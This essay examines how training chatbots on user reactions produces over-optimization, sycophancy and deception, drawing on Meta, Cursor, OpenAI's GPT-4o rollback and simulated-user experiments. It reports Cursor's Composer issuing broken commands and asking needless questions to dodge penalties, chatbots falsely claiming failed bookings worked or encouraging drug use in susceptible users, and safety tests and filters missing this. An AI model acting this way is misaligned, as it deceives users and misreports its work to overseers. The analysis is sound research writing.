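Suppose the transit agency's chatbot gives one of three answers about the fare rise. The first explains both the shortfall and the trains, the second is vague, and the third mentions the trains, thanks the rider warmly and says goodbye. A careful reviewer would rate them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's scores roughly follow quality but are higher for warm answers, so the three get 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. When training uses a single score with a KL penalty, the optimal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, where *r* is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to total 100%. The table shows how the probabilities change as the agency weakens the penalty, with numbers adapted from an example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*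 (2026).

| | Full answer | Vague answer | Warm goodbye | Average predicted score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate training improves the chatbot. Harder training raises the score further but makes the answers worse than they were at the start, a problem called *over-optimization*. The agency would have had trouble predicting this, because the goodbye made up only 2% of the original answers and the reward model ranked the quality of the other 98% correctly.

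Over-optimization is well established in experiments. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, recount, Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that true reward at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalls or falls. Aouad and colleagues worked out how far a developer can usefully go with a given amount of data. If *K* is the divergence allowed and *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

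$$\sqrt{\min(K, \log M)}$$

Once *K* passes log *M*, further training brings no more gain and may do harm. More data raises this limit slowly. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the best gain by only about 40%. The experiments used a large reward model in place of human judges, and the results closely fitted the predicted dependence on *M*. They did not test the formula with human preferences. If the formula also holds for user reactions, collecting more logs is a slow way to make aggressive optimization safe.

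A flawed reward model doesn't always make the retrained model worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount. It still ranks the responses correctly, so training on it is harmless. The damage depends on which behaviors the errors favor, and a developer may not learn that until people are using the retrained model.

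### Training Meta AI to earn hearts

Meta AI users can press and hold a response to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts were more strongly linked to retention, meaning whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of first-day responses with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was linked to 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down to 7% lower odds. The researchers adjusted for differences such as how many prompts people sent on the first day. But people who already like a product may give more hearts, so training a model to get more hearts wouldn't necessarily improve retention.

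Meta trained the reward model on a million responses, 10% of which had received hearts. Hearts were deliberately overrepresented to give the model enough positive examples. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Meta then used it to score ten versions of Meta AI on the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the scores with changes in how often users gave hearts in live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could estimate before a release whether users would give more hearts or fewer. But none of the ten versions had been directly trained to earn hearts, and the forecast may fail for a model that has learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

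Han and colleagues knew of some of those errors. The reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so they expected it to be useful only for tone and style. It also penalized proper refusals, as Peng and colleagues' model did before they corrected its labels. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety score to counteract this.

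The researchers trained three versions of the assistant, all with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and with a weight on hearts of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each score applied to its own set of prompts, so no single response received all three, but the weights still determined how much each score counted, as in the formula. Each version received at least a million prompts in a live test.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
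|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live heart rate, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is almost certainly real, but the evidence for the 9.7% gain is weaker. Its p-value is 0.034, and that calculation treats prompts as independent even though Meta assigned versions by user. Both gains are small in absolute terms. In a million responses, the baseline would get about 1,000 hearts and the aggressive version about 1,280. Roughly 21,000 more responses from the aggressive version would contain "bye".

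The researchers report that helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. The difference of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version is more informative. It means an annotator would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time, so the loss was noticeable but not severe.

People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages in the logs containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training on hearts therefore made the assistant say goodbye habitually. In one conversation, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and got a new farewell each time. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

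Most of the other changes were in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, which suggests that the training most affected people who came for emotional reasons. Han and colleagues considered the moderate version a healthy balance. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score, so that a charming tone can't make up for a bad answer.

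### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Meta trained its AI characters, which are designed for social chat, with the stated goal of increasing engagement. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions, seven from before the public launch in July 2024 and eight released between August 2024 and March 2025. Each round of training began with the latest conversations from internal testers and, after the launch, from the public.

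The main training signal came from a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on paid annotators' choices rather than users' reactions. The annotators read conversations or chatted with the characters themselves, then chose the more engaging of two responses. Meta also trained models to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It used only the predictions for continuing and thumbs-up, as extra scores for ranking candidate responses that might become training examples.

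The researchers had found user signals too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a character's clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so a model predicting thumbs-up favored long answers over questions. Thumbs-up also clustered at the end of conversations, where flattery was common, and the researchers compare this with the flattery problem in ChatGPT. The models could also predict ratings by recognizing a type of conversation that usually got good ratings, or a user who was already happy, without judging the response.

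Annotators' preferences were easier to control but hard to predict. The reward model from November 2024 matched only 55% of annotators' choices in the next batch of interactive chats, where guessing would match 50%. Adding that batch to its training raised the match rate to 67%, which is one reason Meta kept collecting new judgments.

Users' behavior still determined whether a version counted as a success. Each public release went through a seven-day A/B test against the existing model on two measures. *Breadth* is the average share of days on which users engaged with the characters. *Depth* is how much users did, such as how many messages they sent, among those who engaged at all. The last two columns below show *win rates*, or how often the reward model rated the new version's response higher than the previous version's.

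| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

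Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight releases improved both measures, although version 8's estimated change in breadth was slightly negative and within the range of chance. Four releases (10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically clear gains in both. Some of the gains came from a new feature, images. Version 9 introduced images on request, which accounted for all of its 1.7% gain in breadth. In version 10 the characters began sending images unprompted, and the researchers credit that with most of the improvement.

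Depth can mislead because it leaves out people who didn't engage. If a new version drives away casual users, those who remain will be heavier users on average, and depth will rise even if nobody sends more messages. Breadth would probably fall in that case, so reporting both is sensible.

Version 12 was the failure, because people who used it were less active. The reward model had preferred it to version 11 on 70.7% of prompts from public conversations, the highest win rate of any release, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal conversations. The researchers concluded that training had led the model to produce responses the reward model couldn't score reliably. They capped win rates at 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and began treating a large gap between the public and internal win rates as a warning.

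The evidence for the ceiling is thin. The ceiling is based on one failure, and it would also have flagged versions 11 and 14, which were among the most successful. According to the paper's text, versions 13 to 15 kept to the new limits, but its results put version 14 at 68.1%. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes the failure much more clearly, at 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other release.

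The characters also became more upbeat over the project. The share of responses that a language model rated as positive rose from about 45% to 60%. The detailed figures, which stop at version 8, show a rise from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0%. More than half of the rise came before the public launch, so public reactions can't be the main cause. Annotators choosing the more engaging response could have produced much of it.

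A style can also spread without being rewarded. In one experiment, researchers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was imitating earlier turns in the conversations. When a deployer retrains a model on its conversation logs, a previous version wrote those turns, so its habits can pass to the new version.

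### What the two projects could not see

Both projects optimized proxies for a good conversation, but the proxies rewarded different behavior. Users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so training on hearts produced a model that said goodbye too early and asked fewer questions. Depth counts activity, so it favors a character who keeps people talking. Neither measure records whether the user wanted to stop. Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were linked to retention, but they don't report whether their retrained models kept more users. They suspect that the goodbyes may have raised short-term approval but reduced long-term engagement.

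Neither project measured whether the chatbot told live users the truth. In the Meta AI project, the heart model was known to have trouble with facts, and the helpfulness score predicted annotators' preferences without checking facts. Nie and colleagues tested their models on standard exams in general knowledge, math, coding and reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, scores rose from 72.3% for version 2 to 84.5% for version 14, so the training didn't ruin the model's general knowledge. But a model can do well on such a test and still tell users what they want to hear.

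*CharacterFlywheel* presents the characters as a product for entertainment, social connection and wellbeing, but it reports no survey of how users felt and no measure of loneliness or dependence. The researchers tracked refusals, preachy tone, positive sentiment and how well characters followed their instructions, and they screened for unsafe content. A character's cheerful tone is not evidence that the user is happier. If someone sent more messages because they were becoming isolated, the seven-day test would have counted that as a gain in depth.

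Using annotators as the main judges removed some of the noise in user reactions and let Meta ask people to flag repetitive responses and needless refusals. But the annotators' main comparison was still about which response was more engaging. Meta could have asked them which was more honest, or better for the person reading it.

### Retraining within hours

Meta released its character models several weeks apart. Its researchers had a reason to want shorter gaps, because training on prompts from the latest model's conversations gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than training on prompts from earlier versions.

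Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has cut the cycle to hours. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

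$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of success. Releasing an update and collecting the next batch of reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplied together, those figures mean that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The benefit was fewer interruptions, and the reward could capture it because it included a cost for bothering people.

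In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a model that does longer coding tasks. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company can release a new version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for regressions. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. (SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has since acquired Cursor and trained its Grok 4.5 model alongside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).)

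The fast loop also produced reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. It also started asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The Meta AI trained on heart reactions, by contrast, had asked too few questions. Neither reward measured whether a question was useful.

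Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use, because real users are trying to get something done and will complain. That is plausible for programmers, who find out fairly soon whether code works. Complaints are a weaker safeguard for a chatbot that explains a fare rise, since a rider who gets a pleasant but misleading answer may never discover the problem. Even Cursor discovered the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

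Other companies may not have to build such a system from scratch. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source framework that receives data from a live service, computes rewards from user feedback, updates the model and redeploys it automatically. The paper recommends starting with users who have opted in to experiments.

Frequent retraining can correct a reward model's mistakes, because fresh feedback covers whatever the chatbot has recently started doing. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work finding that this slows over-optimization, though the benefit shrinks with each round. But Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the chatbot generates the data used to retrain the reward model. If the chatbot concentrates on responses that the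 reward model overrates, the new data can reinforce the error. They demonstrated this in a small simulation where they knew the true value of every action, and found it most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

Their remedy lowers the scores of responses that the reward model seems to overrate. They estimate the overrating from how the model's judgments change between one retraining and the next. They tried the remedy on a small language model, with a second model in place of human judges, and had a third compare the answers to 817 questions. The corrected version won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. A variant with direct access to the true preferences, which a deployer would not have, won 440 and lost 256.

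## How the loop comes to reward flattery and deception

A feedback loop can make a chatbot less honest even when everyone running it wants honesty. Suppose the transit agency's chatbot occasionally tells riders, wrongly, that all the money from the fare rise will pay for trains. Riders like this answer better than the true one. An A/B test would favor whichever version of the chatbot gives it more often, and retraining would make it more common in later conversations. Nobody at the agency wrote or asked for the false claim, and staff who look only at the score would see an improvement.

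This *selection argument* needs four premises:

1. Some false or flattering messages get better reactions than accurate ones.
2. The chatbot produces such messages at least occasionally.
3. Messages that get better reactions become more common, whether through testing, rewriting or retraining.
4. Nothing else in the process, such as an accuracy check, counts against these messages strongly enough to cancel their advantage.

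None of this depends on anyone's intentions. The loop works by spreading popular messages, but the other premises can fail. If the chatbot never makes the false claim, the loop can't amplify it. A rule like GOV.UK Chat's, which forbids changes that make answers less accurate, would also block the version that blames everything on trains, provided the accuracy checks included questions about the fare.

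The argument applies to flattery as well as false statements. *Sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is the form of the problem that researchers have studied most.

### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics for retraining. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Suppose a user expresses a false belief, and a share *p* of the starting model's responses agree with it while the rest correct it. After training with a KL penalty of strength β, their result implies that the share that agrees will be

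$$p' = \frac{p\,m_A}{p\,m_A + (1-p)\,m_C}$$

Each response's multiplier is *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, as in the warm-goodbye example. *m*<sub>A</sub> is the average multiplier over the agreeing responses, and *m*<sub>C</sub> is the average over the correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common whenever *m*<sub>A</sub> is larger than *m*<sub>C</sub>.

Suppose 10% of the original responses agree, and the reward model gives each of them 0.6 and each correction 0.5. The share that agrees rises to 23% with β at 0.1 and to 94% with β at 0.02. If none of the original responses agree, the share stays at zero.

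Even when people prefer agreement most of the time, light training on their preferences may not make it more common. For example, a model might have ten equally common ways of agreeing with a mistaken rider. People choose each of nine over the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that they choose it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet its average score in a Bradley-Terry reward model is slightly below the correction's, because the fawning answer's very low score outweighs the slightly higher scores of the other nine. Very light training would therefore make agreement a little rarer. Harder training would make it more common by dropping the fawning answer and concentrating on the nine popular ones. A developer who saw sycophancy fall after light training could wrongly expect more training to reduce it further.

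Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the final answer more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and more truthful on the rest.

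Optimizing for people's preferences pushed toward the truth on most of these questions, so it doesn't inevitably favor falsehood. But a developer who looked only at the overall average could miss the large minority of questions on which it pushed away from the truth.

Shapira and colleagues propose lowering a response's score when it agrees with a false belief, by just enough to keep such agreement from rising above its original level. They did not test this remedy. It also requires software that can reliably detect such agreement during training, and the chatbot could learn to exploit that software's mistakes.

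### Whether people reward flattery

The evidence that people rate sycophantic answers more highly is fairly strong, though the size of the effect depends on the comparison. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Half were randomly assigned a model that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and half were assigned one that did not.

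People rated the endorsing model's responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. They were also about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. A second experiment, in which 804 people read prewritten responses to invented conflicts, gave similar results. A deployer choosing between the models by ratings and return visits would have picked the endorsing one, even though it gave worse advice.

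Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a limit to the appeal of flattery. They tested one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, under four sets of instructions: put accuracy first, be gently sycophantic, be strongly sycophantic, or just do the ordinary task. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the model was right 81.9% of the time if told to put accuracy first, 59.6% if given only the ordinary task, and 8.7% if told to be strongly sycophantic.

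About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on their emails. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the rest, but the two sycophantic versions did not score detectably higher than the ordinary one. A developer following ratings like these would have reason not to make the model more accurate under pressure, but not much reason to add flattery. However, only about 50 people used each version in each study, and a company with millions of ratings could detect, and train toward, a much smaller preference.

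*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which includes ratings from a live product, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find ones that could leave users with distorted beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. Examples included Claude confirming elaborate persecution stories and writing a user's romantic messages word for word. Serious cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

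In a separate collection of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got thumbs-up at a higher rate than average. The comparison is observational, and topic could explain part of the gap, because such conversations are most common in areas like relationships and lifestyle, and personal chats also scored well in the ChatGPT data. But a company that trained on those ratings without correcting for topic would still be rewarding the risky conversations.

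### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of the whole process in a live product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI, the updated ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings favored agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

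OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the people who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide whether a model was ready for release measured sycophancy, though the company had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of its expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

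*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes the same decision from the inside. Of the many candidates for the update, a handful scored well enough on intelligence and safety to reach A/B testing, where a version known internally as HH clearly won. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH prolonged conversations too readily and validated users in over-the-top language. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI released HH anyway.

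The daily return figure matters because retention is the usual answer to doubts about ratings, as it was when Meta chose to train on hearts. Here approval and use were both higher for the sycophantic version, so checking one against the other would not have exposed the problem.

The two accounts differ on the cause. The *Times* reports that teams at OpenAI identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's own explanation is more tentative and attributes the problem to several changes. Measuring how much the thumbs signal contributed would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without it, and neither account mentions one.

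Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, experiment with an opt-in trial phase, and announce even subtle changes. In its first statement, OpenAI had said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would help with users who eventually tire of flattery or notice that it has misled them, but some users do neither, and their long-term satisfaction would favor the same answers as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

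### From flattery to lying

Users could at least see ChatGPT's flattery. Five months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown that training on user reactions can also produce lies that users have no way to detect. The experiments used only simulated users.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In most settings another copy of the same model played the user and rated the responses. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, took the best-rated and worst-rated as good and bad examples, and retrained the chatbot on them. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. There were four settings:

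| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encouraged it and stopped mentioning the dangers |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see | Claimed the booking had worked, tried to put the user off the trip, or carried on as if nothing had happened |
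| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Left out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead |
| Political questions | The question reveals the user's opinion | Agreed strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so they decided in advance what would earn a good rating. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on how real people react, but it does test whether training would find and exploit reactions like the ones they scripted if those existed. The result wasn't certain beforehand, because the original chatbot almost always behaved properly outside some of the advice conversations, and the training method could only reinforce things the chatbot happened to say. The harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds.

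Some settings also require stronger assumptions than others. The advice setting is the least realistic, as the researchers acknowledge. Its simulated users enjoy the harmful choice and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The booking setting assumes only that users can't see what the software does behind the scenes, which is normally true. If a rider asks the transit chatbot for a refund and the refund system fails, "Your refund is on its way" will probably get a better rating than "I couldn't process that." The rider will find out eventually, but the rating will already be logged, and the later complaint may be recorded as a separate conversation with its own bad score.

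There is some evidence that real people's feedback can have similar effects. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. Those people were judging answers to factual questions and computer code, where they had some chance of spotting the mistake.

### Singling out susceptible users

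Most people would object if a chatbot encouraged them to take drugs, so one might expect their bad ratings to eliminate the behavior. This would work if the chatbot had to treat everyone alike. Suppose half of all users approve of the chatbot's usual response, while a harmful response gets 90% approval from the 2% of users who are susceptible to it. If only those users receive it, overall approval rises by

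$$0.02 \times (90 - 50) = 0.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

Now suppose everyone receives the harmful response, and approval among the other 98% drops from 50% to 40%. That drop lowers overall approval by 9.8 points, and the 2% it works on add back only 0.8, so overall approval falls by 9 points. Selection on the average score therefore favors the harmful response if only the people it works on receive it, but works against it if everyone does.

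The chatbot doesn't need to be very good at telling the two groups apart. With these numbers, it still gains reward overall if it mistakenly gives the harmful response to 8% of the other users, or about four of them for every susceptible one.

Williams and colleagues tested this in the therapy setting, where they thought it least plausible that all users would reward bad advice. They gave each simulated user a background implying either that the person was gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, which made them susceptible, or that they could make their own decisions. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behavior in that group and acted appropriately with everyone else. The result held even when the backgrounds did not describe the susceptible users as gullible, so other differences between the groups were enough to produce it.

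Nobody had sorted these users into groups or told the chatbot to treat them differently. A deployer that sends everyone the same message can't get this result by accident, but a language model fits each response to the conversation. The researchers did not measure how many real users are susceptible. Their argument assumes that a product with a large audience has some susceptible users, which is hard to dispute, and that conversations contain usable clues to who they are, which will vary by product.

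### Safeguards that partly backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to get the benefits of user feedback without the harm. One was to mix standard safety examples into every round of retraining. This had little effect on the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on public safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

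The other approach used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, whatever rating the user had given. The researchers tried several versions, including one that gave GPT-4o-mini a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often failed to flag this, and users would be less likely to notice it than a missing ticket.

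The public tests missed most of the damage. Training often did not change scores on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test, even when every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. When only 2% did, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. Test questions rarely include the clues that trigger the behavior, so a chatbot that misbehaves with one user in fifty can look fine. The researchers recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

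When prompted to write out its reasoning before responding, one of the trained models nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. Reading such reasoning is therefore an unreliable way to find the problem, especially since it may not reflect how the model arrived at its response.

### Competing for simulated audiences

A year later, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied messages written for an audience rather than conversations with one person. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write product sales pitches, candidates' campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

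For each source, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 different people, who each commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the models in two ways. One taught a model to imitate the messages that most of the audience chose, and the other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. They then had the trained and untrained models compete on 1,024 new sources per task, and used GPT-4o to flag problems in the messages.

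The table shows each trained model's success alongside its problems. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained model no better than the untrained one. "Added numbers" are figures that did not appear in the source, which is how El and Zou define disinformation.

| Task | Model | Trained on | Win rate | False or unsupported claims, before → after | Other problems, before → after |
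|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | choices | 50.1% | misrepresentation, 0.91% → 1.43% | – |
| | Qwen | choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | – |
| | Llama | choices | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | – |
| | Llama | choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | – |
| Elections | Qwen | choices | 52.4% | added numbers, 5.70% → 6.97% | populism, 26.69% → 30.01% |
| | Qwen | choices and comments | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
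| | Llama | choices | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| | Llama | choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | choices | 55.4% | added numbers, 1.66% → 3.97% | unsafe encouragement, 1.60% → 1.69% |
| | Qwen | choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| | Llama | choices | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| | Llama | choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

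Every trained model beat its untrained version, though only barely for Qwen's sales pitches, and 18 of the 20 problem rates went up. The two exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, where added numbers became less common under both kinds of training. Training on reactions amplifies whatever the audience favors, which can include sticking closer to the source.

The abstract makes the results look more dramatic, partly by pairing figures from different models or training methods. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures come from Llama, but from versions trained differently. The version with the 6.3% sales increase was trained on choices alone, and its deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism from a version of Qwen that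 gained only 2.4% in vote share. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and training method.

Relative increases also look large when the starting rate is low. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o judge three times and report how much its answers varied, but this doesn't account for chance variation in what the models wrote. Under the *z* formula for A/B tests, only three of the 20 changes pass the usual threshold of 1.96. Two are the increases in added numbers in Qwen's social media posts, and the third is the decrease in Llama's when it trained on choices and comments. The formula ignores that both versions wrote about the same sources, so a better test might find more. Still, the evidence is mostly in how consistently the rates moved in one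 direction, and the 20 results are far from independent because they share sources and starting models.

The pattern weakened when El and Zou changed the simulated audience. The original audience consisted of characters with short biographies, some of them fictional, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. With simple demographic profiles instead, the trained models again won more often than the untrained ones, but only 13 of the 20 problem rates rose. Misrepresentation and populism increased in every case. Unsafe encouragement mostly fell, as did the rate of added numbers on social media.

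The results also depend on what the judge counted as a problem. El and Zou's example of disinformation on social media is a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78, so the post's number could be true. Their populism check looks for charged phrases such as "take back", which some candidates use without AI. The clearest example of deception is a sales pitch that described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description never mentioned the material. A seller who published that could be breaking consumer protection law.

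El and Zou checked one result with real people. Participants compared sales pitches for 49 products, each with one pitch by the original Llama and one by the version trained on choices and comments. They preferred the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, nearly the same as its win rate in simulation. This is good evidence that training on a simulated audience can make a model more persuasive to humans.

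It is not evidence that humans preferred the false claims, because the judge flagged only 2.6% of the trained Llama's pitches for misrepresentation. At that rate, a set of 49 would contain one or two. Training raised the share of flagged pitches by about a third of a percentage point and the win rate by nearly six points, so most of the gain must have come from something else, probably livelier writing. Misrepresentation could be a side effect of a more enthusiastic style rather than a cause of the wins. To find out, El and Zou would have to compare how often flagged and unflagged pitches won. The customer ends up with the wrong watch case either way, but if false claims don't help sell the product, a deployer can remove them without losing many sales.

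### What carries over to larger models and live products

Both sets of experiments used models that were small even at the time. Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of harm in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of their main model. Even that model is far smaller than those behind leading chatbots, which also get much more safety training. Larger models are probably better at avoiding accidental falsehoods, but they should also be better at picking up clues about the person they are talking to.

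The evidence from large models is more about their rewards than about the finished chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. On a set of artificial prompts, it sometimes gave a higher score to the response more likely to distort the user's beliefs or take over their decisions. A reward model built from thumbs-up ratings is unlikely to do better than one trained to favor honesty.

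The GPT-4o episode does support Cursor's argument that real users will complain. OpenAI withdrew HH within days. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT's most vocal users objected right away, and one of them got it to agree that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. El and Zou point out that real customers, unlike their simulated ones, can also look things up and punish a seller for false claims.

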